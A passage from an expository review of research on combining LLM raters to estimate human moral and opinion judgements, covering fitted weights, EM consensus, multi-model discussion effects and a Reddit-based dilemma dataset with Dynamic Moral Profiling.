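| Best single rater | Yes, to choose it | Baseline | Baseline |
| Simple average | No | Poor | Worse than baseline |
| Non-negative least squares | Yes | About 52% lower | About 75% lower |
| Convex weights | Yes | About 52% lower | About 71% lower |

Because MSE squares each error, a 52% reduction in MSE makes the typical error about 31% smaller, and a 75% reduction halves it. The error of the fitted mixes kept falling with more raters, but each new one reduced it by less than the one before.

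Non-negative least squares used about 18 of the 100 raters on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens, and gave the rest a weight of zero. Even a good rater can get a zero if another rater gives nearly the same scores. A researcher could not have saved money by running only the 18 prompts used on ETHICS, because identifying them required scores from all 100.

These figures are averages, whereas the hull condition limits the error on every scenario. An MSE of 0.01 could mean that every score is off by 0.1, or that 990 of 1,000 scores are exact and the other ten are off by the full length of the scale.

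### How many raters pure noise would require

To explain why a target might lie near the hull, Collina and colleagues describe raters as noisy attempts to match it. They assume that each rater's score on a scenario is an independent draw between 0 and 1 whose expected value is the target score. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, then limits the probability that the simple average of K raters misses a given score by more than ε:

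P(miss > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Kε²)

With n scenarios, the probability of at least one such miss is at most n times as large. Requiring that to be below a chosen failure probability, δ, and solving for K gives

K > [ln(2n) − ln δ] / (2ε²)

For 1,000 scenarios, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the right-hand side is (7.601 + 2.996)/0.02 = 529.8. A panel of 530 raters would therefore have at least a 95% chance of being within 0.1 of the target on all 1,000 scenarios simultaneously. The required panel size grows slowly with the number of scenarios, reaching only 876 raters for a million. Tightening the tolerance has a larger effect, as halving it to 0.05 for 1,000 scenarios would require 2,120 raters.

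The experiment had only 100 raters, for which the same formula guarantees a tolerance of about 0.23. However, the small panel does not explain the simple average's poor result. The bound is conservative because it covers the worst case. Under the same assumptions, the simple average of 100 raters should have one hundredth of a typical rater's mean squared error (MSE). If each rater's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, each rater's MSE would be about 0.04 and the simple average's would be about 0.0004. The assumptions allow some raters to be noisier than others, but a single rater could beat the average only if its error variance were less than a hundredth of the panel's mean variance.

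On MovieLens the best single rater beat the simple average, and on ETHICS the fitted weights did much better than equal ones. The raters' errors therefore almost certainly do not average to zero, or are not independent, or both. The likely reason is that one model produced all the scores, from prompts that one other model had reworded. Even if the rewordings were independent draws, the scores would gather around whatever GPT-4.1 mini answers under a typical rewording. That answer need not match its answer to the original prompt, and there is even less reason to expect it to match what people think of a film, so the error formula counts the gap as shared error.

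In another of the paper's examples, the simple average should also work. Rival drug companies sponsor medical AI systems, and each system leans towards its sponsor's products. If every company takes part, the leanings cancel and the simple average is exactly what the doctor wants. The experiments support a weaker idea, that the raters err in enough different directions for some unequally weighted average to come close. This idea is consistent with the simple average's failure, but it gives no formula for how many raters are enough.

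Collina and colleagues also tried philosophical personas instead of uniform rewordings. A persona committed to a moral theory should err in the direction of that theory, so there is no reason to expect these raters' errors to average to zero. Suppose people score a kind lie at 0.6, a utilitarian persona scores it at 0.9 and a rule-following persona scores it at 0.1. A weight of ⅝ on the utilitarian and ⅜ on the rule-follower matches the human score. The simple average of nine utilitarians and one rule-follower is 0.82, and adding more raters in the same proportions would not change it. The simple average depends on how many personas of each kind the researcher wrote, and fitted weights can correct for this. The hull is also likely to be wider with personas this different than with rewordings of one instruction.

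### The same model on both sides

The 52% reduction on ETHICS measures how well a hundred prompts reproduce the scores from another prompt to the same model. If GPT-4.1 mini gets people's views wrong in the same way under every wording, the mistake is in both the target scores and the simulated raters' scores, so it cancels when they are compared. For example, if people find white lies 0.2 more acceptable than the model does under every prompt, the experiment doesn't count that difference as error.

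This is a smaller problem for the paper's own purpose, because Collina and colleagues wanted to know whether a mix of imperfect raters can come closer to some target than any one of them. They describe their experiments as simple and stylised. A test of how well such a mix predicts human moral judgements would need people's graded ratings of the same scenarios as its target. The ETHICS labels are not a good substitute, since for most tasks they only sort answers into two categories, and its creators had removed the cases on which people disagreed.

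Running the original prompt a second time would also have shown how much its scores vary by chance. If the two sets of scores differed by about as much as the fitted mix differed from the target, the remaining error would be mostly chance, and better weights could not remove it.

### How much of the gain is rescaling

If a panel's scores are all twice as high as they should be, halving them removes the error. Non-negative least squares can do this because its weights can add up to any positive number. The method is equivalent to choosing convex weights and then multiplying the result by a free factor.

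Comparing the two kinds of fitted weights therefore isolates the effect of multiplying all scores by a common factor. On ETHICS, this made almost no difference. On MovieLens, it reduced the remaining error from 29% to 25% of the baseline, so 71 of the 75 percentage points of error reduction were achievable without it.

Convex weights can still change how spread out a panel's scores are. Suppose people score two acts 0.2 and 0.8, while one simulated rater gives 0 and 1 and another gives 0.4 and 0.6. Both raters rank the acts correctly, but neither matches the human scores, and their average matches them exactly. A hundred raters probably include some that use the extremes and others that stay near the middle, so the fitted weights can combine them to match the human spread.

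A fairer comparison would correct the best single rater by replacing its rating x with a + bx, fitting a and b on the same training scenarios. None of the four methods does this. If the corrected rater achieved most of the 52%, the gain would come mainly from calibration, and a researcher could do without the other 99 prompts. The constant a matters as well as the slope b. The definition of the hull permits a constant shift, but the experiments did not fit one, so if every rater is 0.1 too high on every scenario, every convex mix is also 0.1 too high.

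This check is especially important for MovieLens because average ratings by many viewers tend to fall in a narrow range. For ten popular films that the paper uses in another experiment, the averages run only from 0.70 to 0.89 of the maximum. A model that scores films from 0 (hated) to 100 (an all-time favourite) need not stay within that range.

### Survey answers from real people

The third test used real people's answers from OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 American opinion survey questions introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* The raters were nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all from the GPT-3 generation, and each target was a single respondent. Collina and colleagues coded the respondent's answer as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for every other, and compared it with the probabilities each model gave the options. They report results for every possible subset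 of the nine models on four surveys, with 50 randomly chosen respondents from each survey.

Non-negative least squares consistently had lower error than the best single model. It usually beat or matched convex weights and the simple average, so equal weighting was less of a disadvantage here than with the hundred prompts. This fits the evidence that errors are less correlated between different models than between repeated answers from one model.

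Rescaling could matter more in this test. Suppose a model always puts all its probability on one option and is right half the time. Its squared error is 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 1. Halving its probabilities reduces the average to 0.75, although its top answer to every question stays the same. On a question with four options, giving each a probability of ¼ also produces an error of 0.75. Least squares can make this reduction with a single weight of one half, whereas convex weights require mixing in a less confident model. Overconfidence was a problem in these data. For example, text-davinci-003, one of the nine models, put approval of President Biden above 99%.

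*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with four of the same authors, moved from individuals to groups. Its target was the share of a demographic group that chose each answer, and this time it fitted a constant as well as non-negative weights. On surveys from 2017 and 2021, the fitted mixes were substantially closer to the groups' answers than the best single model or the simple average, and they improved as more models were added. Some groups were harder to match than others. The paper notes that a small average error is necessary for the theory's worst-case condition but does not guarantee it.

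Most of the survey questions are not about whether an act is wrong, and MovieLens is about taste in films. The paper's targets for films and opinions come from people, but its moral target was made by a model, so the paper has no test against human ratings of moral scenarios.

### The price of the weights

Of the four methods, only the simple average needs no target scores. Fitting weights as the ETHICS experiment did would require human ratings of 800 scenarios. That could be worthwhile for a researcher with tens of thousands more scenarios to estimate, but not for one with only a few hundred.

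With fewer human ratings, equal weights may work better. Economists have long known of a "forecast combination puzzle", in which simple averages of forecasts beat weights that should in theory be better. One common explanation, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), is that the weights have to be estimated, which introduces error. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes how Smith and Wallis showed that the simple average can do better when the ideal weights are close to equal. In the ETHICS experiment, the fitted weights were far from equal, with about 82 of the 100 at zero, and there were eight training scenarios for every weight. A researcher with human ratings of only 50 scenarios would have twice as many weights as ratings. Fitting just a slope and a constant to the simple average would then be safer, and it would correct some of the same errors.

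## Combining different models by weights or by discussion

The fitted weights in the last experiment required target scores. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates weights from the models' ratings alone, treating a model as reliable if it tends to agree with the others. Other researchers let models discuss an act before rating it. Neither method uses human ratings, so both can increase agreement among the models without making their ratings more accurate.

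### Estimating reliability from agreement

The scenarios were 42,501 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o mini shortened each post to about 100 words. Models scored each act from 0 (immoral) to 1 (acceptable) by the standards of justice, virtue, deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism and common sense. They were prompted to represent a wide range of people. The main panel was GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 13B.

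Yuan and colleagues assume that by each standard an act is either acceptable or not, and that nobody observes this label. Model k's scores for acceptable acts follow a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1, with mean μ₁ₖ and standard deviation σ₁ₖ. Its scores for unacceptable acts follow another curve, with μ₀ₖ and σ₀ₖ. A reliable model has means that are far apart and small standard deviations. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical procedure, estimates the labels and the curves in turn:

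1. Start every model with means of 0.8 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.1.
2. Use the curves to compute the probability that each act is acceptable. If f₁ₖ and f₀ₖ are the heights of model k's two curves at the score it gave, then γᵢ = Πf₁ₖ / (Πf₁ₖ + Πf₀ₖ), where Π multiplies over the models.
3. Use those probabilities to re-estimate the curves. For example, μ₁ₖ = Σγᵢxᵢₖ / Σγᵢ, an average of the model's scores that gives more weight to acts that are probably acceptable.
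4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The final γᵢ is the consensus. GPT-4o mini's estimated means were 0.66 and 0.42, and Llama 2's were 0.53 and 0.40. With these curves, a score of 0.3 from GPT-4o mini multiplies the odds that an act is unacceptable by about 30, compared with about 2.5 for the same score from Llama 2.

The consensus is the probability of a yes/no label, so it is a poor estimate of a mean rating. If all four models score an act 0.6, the simple average is 0.6 but the consensus is 0.99, partly because step 2 multiplies the models' evidence as if their errors were independent. Claude's 0.6 alone would give 0.81, and if the other three models only repeated Claude's errors, their scores should not raise the consensus above 0.81.

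### Agreement with the consensus

Yuan and colleagues turned the consensus and each model's scores into verdicts, counting anything above 0.5 as acceptable, and compared them using F1, which is 100 when two sets of verdicts match exactly and falls when one set calls an act acceptable and the other does not. They later added a fake rater that gives 0 or 1 at random, shown in the last row of the table.

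| Rater | Justice | Virtue | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88.7 | 83.0 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.8 | 67.6 | 74.5 | 78.2 | 60.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.1 | 77.1 | 56.5 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.3 | 63.4 | 37.7 | 41.6 | 45.1 |
| Random rater | 55.6 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 41.8 |

On deontology and utilitarianism, Llama 2 agreed with the consensus less than the random rater did, so Yuan and colleagues adjusted it for those two theories. They copied the tokens that spell each theory's name and trained the copies' embeddings, along with a small output layer. The training rewarded scores close to the consensus and penalised large changes to the words' original meaning. Llama 2's F1 rose to 59.0 on deontology and 49.8 on utilitarianism.

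Much of the original gap came from neutral answers, because a score of exactly 0.5 counted as unacceptable. When Yuan and colleagues counted it as acceptable, the unadjusted Llama 2 scored 56.6 and 65.6, and the adjustment added only 11.5 and 3.0 points. In a panel of four Llama models, the same adjustment lowered the weakest model's F1 on both theories. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a clear consensus to learn from.

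The random rater's scores are unrelated to the other models', so its two curves are nearly identical and EM gives its votes almost no weight. Adding it changed the other models' F1 scores by less than 0.1. With a simple average, the random rater agreed with the combined verdict more than any real model did, scoring between 72 and 81. This is because the real models' scores cluster near the middle, and whenever their average lies between 0.375 and 0.625, a fifth score of 0 or 1 decides the verdict. A median would also have limited the random rater's influence, but Yuan and colleagues compared EM only with the mean.

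### Errors that the consensus cannot reveal

EM can easily detect a random rater because no other model shares its errors. But it never compares the scores with human ratings, so it cannot detect an error that every model shares. If one model matched people where all the others were too strict, EM would treat its disagreement as error. The adjustment would then train that model to repeat the others' mistake, raising its F1 while moving its scores further from human ratings.

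Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence rather than correctness, but they also treat a successful adjustment as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. However, a model can also learn a consensus that is consistently mistaken.

Their small human comparison is therefore the more relevant test. People recruited online judged 400 of the acts by deontological and utilitarian standards. The consensus matched 56% of their verdicts on deontology and 61% on utilitarianism, compared with 50% for coin flips. On acts that people called totally moral or totally immoral, it matched 68% and 78%. The comparison did not include the simple average or any single model, so it doesn't show whether the EM weights helped.

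One group of ten people from Asia and another from Europe judged ten further cases, which illustrate the errors. In one, a man bought an Xbox for his nephews, then sold it because they were neglecting school. Both groups found this acceptable by both standards, but the models' consensus was that it was unacceptable by both.

### Six models before and after discussion

Discussion changes human verdicts too. Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami found that groups made more utilitarian judgements than individuals. According to the highlights in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), a Marginal Revolution blog post on their study, people's individual judgements did not change, so some had agreed to a group verdict they did not share.

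*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same shift in six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. In the solo condition, a model argued about a dilemma and rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to harm someone for the greater good. In the group condition, two or three simulated raters discussed the dilemma for six rounds, aiming to reach a consensus. Each then gave a final rating that the prompt described as private.

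On personal dilemmas, where the harm is direct, all six models gave higher ratings after discussion. The average shift was 0.64 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 1.9. If a model working alone rated an act 5 or above in 20% of calls, it would do so in about 32% after discussion. The shift was smallest for GPT-4.1 (0.57), which changed only in groups larger than two, and largest for Gemma 3 (1.65). On impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is less direct, ratings showed no detectable change.

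In one published transcript, two raters discuss a parent who must hand over one child to a murderous doctor or lose both. The first rater gave 2, the second 3, the first then 4 and the second 5, each praising the other's previous reply. Their final private ratings were 7 and 6. Unlike the models, the people in the earlier study had not changed their private judgements.

The mechanism also differed between human groups and groups of models. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* studied human groups by varying whether the best outcome requires acting and whether it requires breaking a norm. This separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for inaction. Keshmirian and colleagues summarise the human evidence as showing that groups are more sensitive to consequences, while the other two factors stay roughly stable. The models they tested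 showed no common pattern. In groups, Llama 3.3 favoured the greater good even when this broke a norm, Gemma 3 did so only when it broke no norm, and Qwen3 and QwQ became more willing to endorse acting.

The choice of models in a discussion can reverse the shift towards utilitarian verdicts. In follow-up tests, pairs of the same model moved 0.29 towards these verdicts, while pairs of different models moved 0.30 away from them. But pairs of models of different sizes moved 1.40 towards them, so mixing different models doesn't reliably prevent the shift.

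A utilitarian shift during discussion could bring a model closer to the human mean by luck, because most models in the Greatest Good Benchmark accepted less instrumental harm than people did. Keshmirian and colleagues did not test this. They asked people how utilitarian a sample of the models' arguments was, and the answers correlated at 0.58 with the models' ratings. This shows that the models' ratings fit their arguments, but not that people would rate the acts the same way.

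### Discussion and the Moral Machine

*The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, by Todorov, Müller and colleagues, compares the outcome of discussion between models with human judgements. The human judgements came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers generated 1,000 such dilemmas using the method from *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023). Five models (Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek) voted privately, then discussed any disagreement for up to five rounds.

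The researchers estimated how much each of nine attributes, such as being human rather than an animal, changes the probability of being spared. They averaged the absolute differences from the human estimates. Discussion raised the number of dilemmas with unanimous judgements from 364 to 947, but it also raised this average difference from 0.209 to 0.315.

The results for humans and animals show why. Before discussion, the effect of being human on who was saved ranged from 0.14 for Llama to 1.00 for Grok, and the models' average was within 0.03 of the effect among people. After discussion, every model's effect was at least 0.95, and the group's was 0.37 above people's. The models had settled on always saving humans, but people have a more moderate preference. Discussion did help on two attributes, age and gender.

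Before discussion, the five models were off by 0.277 on average, and pooling their votes reduced the error to 0.209. After discussion, the models were off by 0.313 on average and the group decision by 0.315, so combining them no longer helped. About a third of the increase in the group's error came from the individual models getting worse, and the rest came from their errors no longer cancelling out.

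Qwen was closest to people before discussion, with an average difference of 0.111, but the difference rose to 0.320 afterwards. It was also most often in the initial minority, and starting in the minority multiplied the odds of changing a vote by about 27. EM might well have had a similar problem, since a reliability score based on agreement would probably have ranked Qwen last.

Some of the apparent effect of discussion may come from forcing the group to give a single verdict, whereas the pooled votes preserve a split of three to two. A plain majority vote, which Todorov and colleagues did not test, would also have turned moderate preferences into strong ones. The estimates for obeying the law also look reversed. They imply that the models prefer to spare people who cross on red, but in a published transcript four of the five argue for the opposite. Switching the sign would lower the two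 overall differences to about 0.13 and 0.24 but leave the increase almost unchanged.

### How discussion breaks independence

The error formula for a simple average assumed that each rater's own errors are independent. Suppose that after discussion the panel's average is Σwₖxₖ + d, where xₖ is rater k's original rating, wₖ is that rater's influence on the outcome, and d is a push that the discussion gives everyone. If the influences add up to one, the formula becomes

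MSE = (b + d)² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² Σwₖ²

With K equally influential raters, Σwₖ² is 1/K, as before. If one of five raters has an influence of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, the sum is 0.4, so individual errors cancel only as well as they would among 2.5 independent raters. If everyone adopts one rater's view, the sum is 1 and no individual errors cancel. Convergence is harmless only if the raters converge on their original average and d is zero. The push can increase or reduce the constant bias b, depending on its direction.

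Personas can also influence each other through arguments. In Zohny (2025), *Simulating Ethics*, two panels of six personas debated how to allocate scarce ventilators, and some members were replaced between the debates. A blog post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute reports that the consequentialist, who took part in both, changed sides in the second after weighing drawbacks such as lawsuits. A legal adviser new to that panel may have prompted the change, but with only two debates it could also be chance.

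A researcher who records private ratings before discussion can still average them and measure how far the discussion moved the panel. The size of that shift may not carry over to a panel of another size. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or overturn its preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to the number of models.

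## Everyday dilemmas on which people disagree

When nearly everyone condemns an act, a panel can estimate people's verdicts well just by finding the majority view, but when people are divided, it must also estimate the size of each side accurately. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on both kinds of case. The cases came from the Reddit forum that Yuan and colleagues also used, where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

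### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, with 684,360 direct replies, which usually contain a verdict and a reason. They kept the two main verdicts, "at fault" and "not at fault", and treated them as "unacceptable" and "acceptable". They dropped the rarer verdicts that everyone or no one was at fault.

Raw posts would have made a poor test, because models tend to favour the narrator and were probably trained on many forum threads. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o mini retell each post without the forum's typical framing. They then asked it three times whether the retelling still looked like forum content, and kept only the 7.2% of posts it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, or about 32 each.

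The retelling removed a large bias. With the original posts, the models' verdicts were close to people's when over 90% of commenters supported the narrator, but much less close when over 90% were against the narrator. The KL divergence, a measure of difference that is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.12 in the first case and above 0.35 in the second. After the retelling, it was 0.12 and 0.14.

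However, the commenters had judged the original posts, while the models judged the retellings. In a check with 100 participants, readers of the two versions mostly gave the same answers about who was involved and what the dispute was about, but the check did not include verdicts. The models also had to judge "the main actor", and it is not always obvious who that is. One published retelling concerns a 16-year-old cashier and her sister, a supervisor who disciplines her, and it is unclear which of them wrote the post. A model that judged the wrong sister would seem to disagree with people even if it shared their moral views.

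### Measuring the distance

For each dilemma, Russo and colleagues called a model as many times as there were human verdicts. The distance is the gap between the two shares of "acceptable" verdicts:

Δᵢ = |P_human(acceptable) − P_model(acceptable)|

With only two possible verdicts, this is the same as the total variation distance. For example:

People: 26 of 40 say acceptable (0.65). Model: 38 of 40 calls say acceptable (0.95).
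Distance: |0.65 − 0.95| = 0.30.

### Models, personas and a mixed panel

The table gives the average distance over all the dilemmas at two temperatures. Lower is better.

| Set-up | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of all ten models | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| o1 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| o3-mini | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Personas with inferred traits | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Personas with sampled age and gender | 0.29 | 0.34 |
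| Claude 3 Opus | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Large | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.34 | 0.38 |

With plain prompting, OpenAI's three models came closest to people. All ten models date from early 2025 or before.

The mixed panel pooled verdicts from all ten models, choosing models at random when a dilemma needed more than ten verdicts. At temperature 1, it beat its best member, o1, by only 0.01. The paper reports that the panel was significantly better than every alternative, but its chart of the tests shows a lead of 0.03 over the closest rival, labelled o1-mini, so it is unclear whether the tests support the 0.01 lead over o1. The panel's advantage over its typical member was much larger, since the ten models' individual distances average 0.29.

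The researchers used two versions of the personas. In the first, each call to the model included an age and a gender, sampled from what forum users had reported about themselves. In the second, the researchers inferred each commenter's age, gender and partisanship from the Reddit forums where that person had posted. Earlier work had scored forums from −1 to 1 on each trait, and the researchers averaged these forum scores over each person's comments. For example, someone with 30 comments in a forum scoring 0.6 and 10 in a forum scoring −0.2 would get (30 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.2)/40 = 0.4. The prompt gave the model all three scores and explained what they meant.

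Both versions did worse than plain prompting of OpenAI's models. The paper does not name the model that played the personas, so readers cannot separate the personas' effect from that model's own accuracy.

A higher temperature reduced the distance for every set-up, by 0.03 to 0.12. It had hardly helped with Fortuna and Bertalanič's Fermi questions, but those each had a single true answer. Here the target is a split between two verdicts, which a model cannot reproduce if it gives the same verdict on every call.

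### Why error rises as people disagree

Russo and colleagues gave each dilemma a consensus score, from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity, and divided the dilemmas into five bands of 323 or 324 dilemmas each. In the band from 0.9 to 1, the models were close to people. In the most divided band, the average distance from people was about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the mixed panel. Even the best models often gave the same verdict on almost every call. In the first version of the paper, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report that this verdict was usually "acceptable".

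Much of this pattern is arithmetic. A rater that always gives the majority's verdict has a distance equal to the share of people in the minority. Using the middle of each band, its error rises ninefold, from a distance of 0.05 where people agree most to 0.45 where they are most divided. A model may therefore have a larger error on divisive dilemmas only because its answers vary too little, so the larger error doesn't show that it understands those dilemmas less well.

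By the same calculation, always giving the majority's verdict would produce an average distance of about 0.25, and so would splitting the verdicts evenly on every dilemma. An even split is nearly right for divisive dilemmas but badly wrong for clear ones. Only o1, o3-mini and the mixed panel did better than these baselines, and none by more than 0.03.

Calling every act acceptable is a third baseline, but its score depends on a figure that differs between the two versions of the paper. In the published text, 63% of the verdicts are "at fault" and 27% are "not at fault", while the 2025 version reverses these figures. Other studies of the forum support the 2025 version. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) covers 369,161 posts, in which an average of 31% of the verdicts were negative. If the 2025 version is right, a rater that calls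 everything acceptable would score about 0.3, which is better than five of the ten models.

High consensus also does not guarantee a small error. If a model always gives the minority's verdict, its distance is c, which grows as people agree more. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) found a similar pattern in relationship advice, where models recommended leaving a partner less often than people did. The gap between the models and each post's top comment was 0.17 on posts where at least half of the comments favoured leaving, and 0.34 on posts where at least 80% did, which include clear cases of abuse or infidelity. Researchers can therefore use consensus to judge a panel's accuracy only if they know whether the panel leans the same way as the public on that type of question.

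### A narrower range of values

Russo and colleagues also compared the values mentioned in the written reasons that people and models gave. They extracted these with Value Kaleidoscope, a language model that identifies values in text, and got 3,783 different expressions. Many were too specific to tally, such as "emotional well-being of your brother". An algorithm grouped the expressions into 73 clusters by similarity of meaning, GPT-4o mini named and tidied the clusters, and five annotators merged and corrected them. Four of the five arrived at the same 60 values.

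Nine of the ten values that the models mentioned most often were also in people's top ten, but the models' mentions were much more concentrated on their top ten. Those values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People mentioned some values relatively more often than the models did, such as inclusivity, convenience and communication.

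On average, people mentioned a more varied mix of values within each dilemma than models did, as measured by normalised entropy. This is 0 when every mention is of the same value and 1 when mentions are spread evenly over all the values. It averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. If the scale covers all 60 values, these figures correspond to about ten and seven equally common values per dilemma, respectively.

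The size of the gap depends partly on how the annotators defined the categories. "Welfare", "well-being" and "care" are separate values in the list, so a model that always used one of these words would seem to draw on fewer values than a group of people who used all three to make the same point. The human reasons also come from about 32 people per dilemma, and 32 reasons from any one of them would probably include fewer values. This second explanation does not justify a narrow range of values in a panel of simulated raters, though, because the panel is supposed to represent many people.

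In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of ethical judgements, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But people and models differed in the moral grounds they relied on.

### Dynamic Moral Profiling

If models give lopsided verdicts because they consider too few values, supplying them with a wider range might restore the spread. Russo and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling (DMP), which replaces a persona's age or politics with a set of moral priorities:

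1. Record which of the 60 values appear in each human reason, and compute how common each value is across the whole dataset. Call these frequencies G₀.
2. For each topic, obtain a separate set of frequencies, Gₜ, from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of shares. It is centred on G₀, and a number α controls how closely each topic follows the overall pattern. The researchers used α = 10.
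3. For each dilemma, draw one value profile from its topic's frequencies for every human verdict. A profile contains a few values, such as the three most important, with weights that add up to 1.
4. Give the model one profile per call, and instruct it to judge the dilemma entirely by that profile and to explain its verdict.
5. Compute the share of "acceptable" verdicts and compare it with the human share.

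In one post in the dataset, the writer asks whether it is okay not to pay for a brother's graduate school. The writer can afford it but has two children. The profiles contain no verdicts, but one that puts most weight on family might lead the model to call the refusal unacceptable, while one that stresses parental responsibility might lead it to accept the refusal. If both kinds of profile are common for this topic, the verdicts will be split.

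DMP reduced the average distance to 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the mixed panel. In the most divided dilemmas, the distance fell from 31 points to 5. The models' reasons also became more varied, as the ten most common values fell from 81.6% of mentions to 51.3%. Russo and colleagues tried the same procedure with the six categories of moral foundations theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty. This did not improve on the existing methods, so using a few broad values in the same proportions as people do was not enough.

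The 5-point figure is surprisingly low. On an evenly split dilemma, even a model with exactly the right probability of answering "acceptable" would miss by about 7 points on average through chance alone, because the share in 32 independent calls has a standard deviation of √(0.25/32) = 0.088. Reducing the average error to 5 points would take about 64 calls per dilemma. Averaging the verdicts of several runs before computing the distance could explain the figure, but the paper does not mention this step.

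Predicting an even split on every dilemma would also give a distance of about 5 points in the most divided band. DMP's overall distance of 8 points is stronger evidence for it, because predicting even splits would give about 25 overall. If the bands have equal weight, DMP's distance in the other four must average nearly 9 points, so it did worse where people agreed more.

### Whether the gain needs similar human data

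To test DMP on new cases, Russo and colleagues collected 300 more dilemmas that they had not used to build the list of values. The distance fell from 24 points with the mixed panel to 11 with DMP. This 13-point drop is almost as large as the 14-point drop in the main dataset, which suggests that DMP doesn't need people's reasons about the dilemmas it is applied to. But the new dilemmas came from the same forum, so the test does not show whether the profiles would work for another population or for questions such as medical policy.

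It is less clear how much the topic-specific part matters. The researchers varied α and found average distances of 18.2 points for α = 1, 13.7 for 5, 8.0 for 10, 11.6 for 20 and 14.2 for 50. Every setting beat the mixed panel, but the best one was chosen on the same dilemmas that produced the headline result. The strong effect of α is also odd. In the usual calculation, the estimated frequency of value k in a topic is

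(mentions of k in the topic + α × G₀(k)) / (all mentions in the topic + α)

For a topic with 1,000 mentions, raising α from 10 to 50 would increase the weight on the overall frequencies only from 1% to 5%, which seems unlikely to raise the error from 8.0 to 14.2 points. The paper's description also fits a procedure that draws each topic's frequencies at random around the overall ones, in which case the profiles would contain little information about the topic. Testing the model with profiles from the wrong topic would have shown whether this was the case.

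Another useful comparison would be a panel whose shares are pulled towards one half by an amount fitted to human verdicts. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested a similar correction on opinion surveys. A small Llama model's answers to the OpinionQA questions had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.22 from people's. Fitting a single temperature for all questions reduced this to 0.17. Training the model on the human answer shares for 70% of the questions reduced it to 0.13 on questions it had not seen, so fitting the temperature achieved more than half of the improvement that training did.

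Jo also found that training on one topic helped with another only to the extent that the two were related, as politics and trust in institutions are. DMP may have the same limit, although it changes the prompt, not the model. Its human data also differ from Jo's, since it uses people's reasons rather than the share of people who gave each answer.

### Whose verdicts these are

The forum's users are not a random sample of any country. They write in English, and Russo and colleagues caution that the verdicts probably reflect Western, Anglo-American norms. Reddit users are also young, with 44% aged 18 to 29, according to Yudkin and colleagues.

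Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, identified 105,376 forum users who stated their age and gender in their posts. 69% of these users were women, and the median birth year was 1998. Women also wrote 81% of the 126,716 verdicts in the main analysis. Users who never mention their age or gender may differ, but a panel that matches this forum's verdicts could be matching the judgements of mostly young women.

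Commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender, and slightly more lenient towards people close to their own age. Effects this small could help explain why personas with an age and a gender did not reproduce the spread of verdicts. If men and women differ by a few points on a typical dilemma, mixing male and female personas cannot turn a near-unanimous panel into an evenly divided one. Most of the disagreement must come from differences within these groups.

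Some evidence suggests that the forum resembles the wider American public. Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 people, chosen to match the US census, to describe a time when they worried that they had been in the wrong. Other participants rated how wrong the behaviour was. Across 29 types of dilemma, such as broken promises and invasions of privacy, these ratings correlated at 0.68 with the forum's rate of negative verdicts, so the two groups tend to condemn the same types of behaviour. But the correlation compares averages for whole types, so it does not show whether the public would split in the same proportions as the forum on a particular dilemma.

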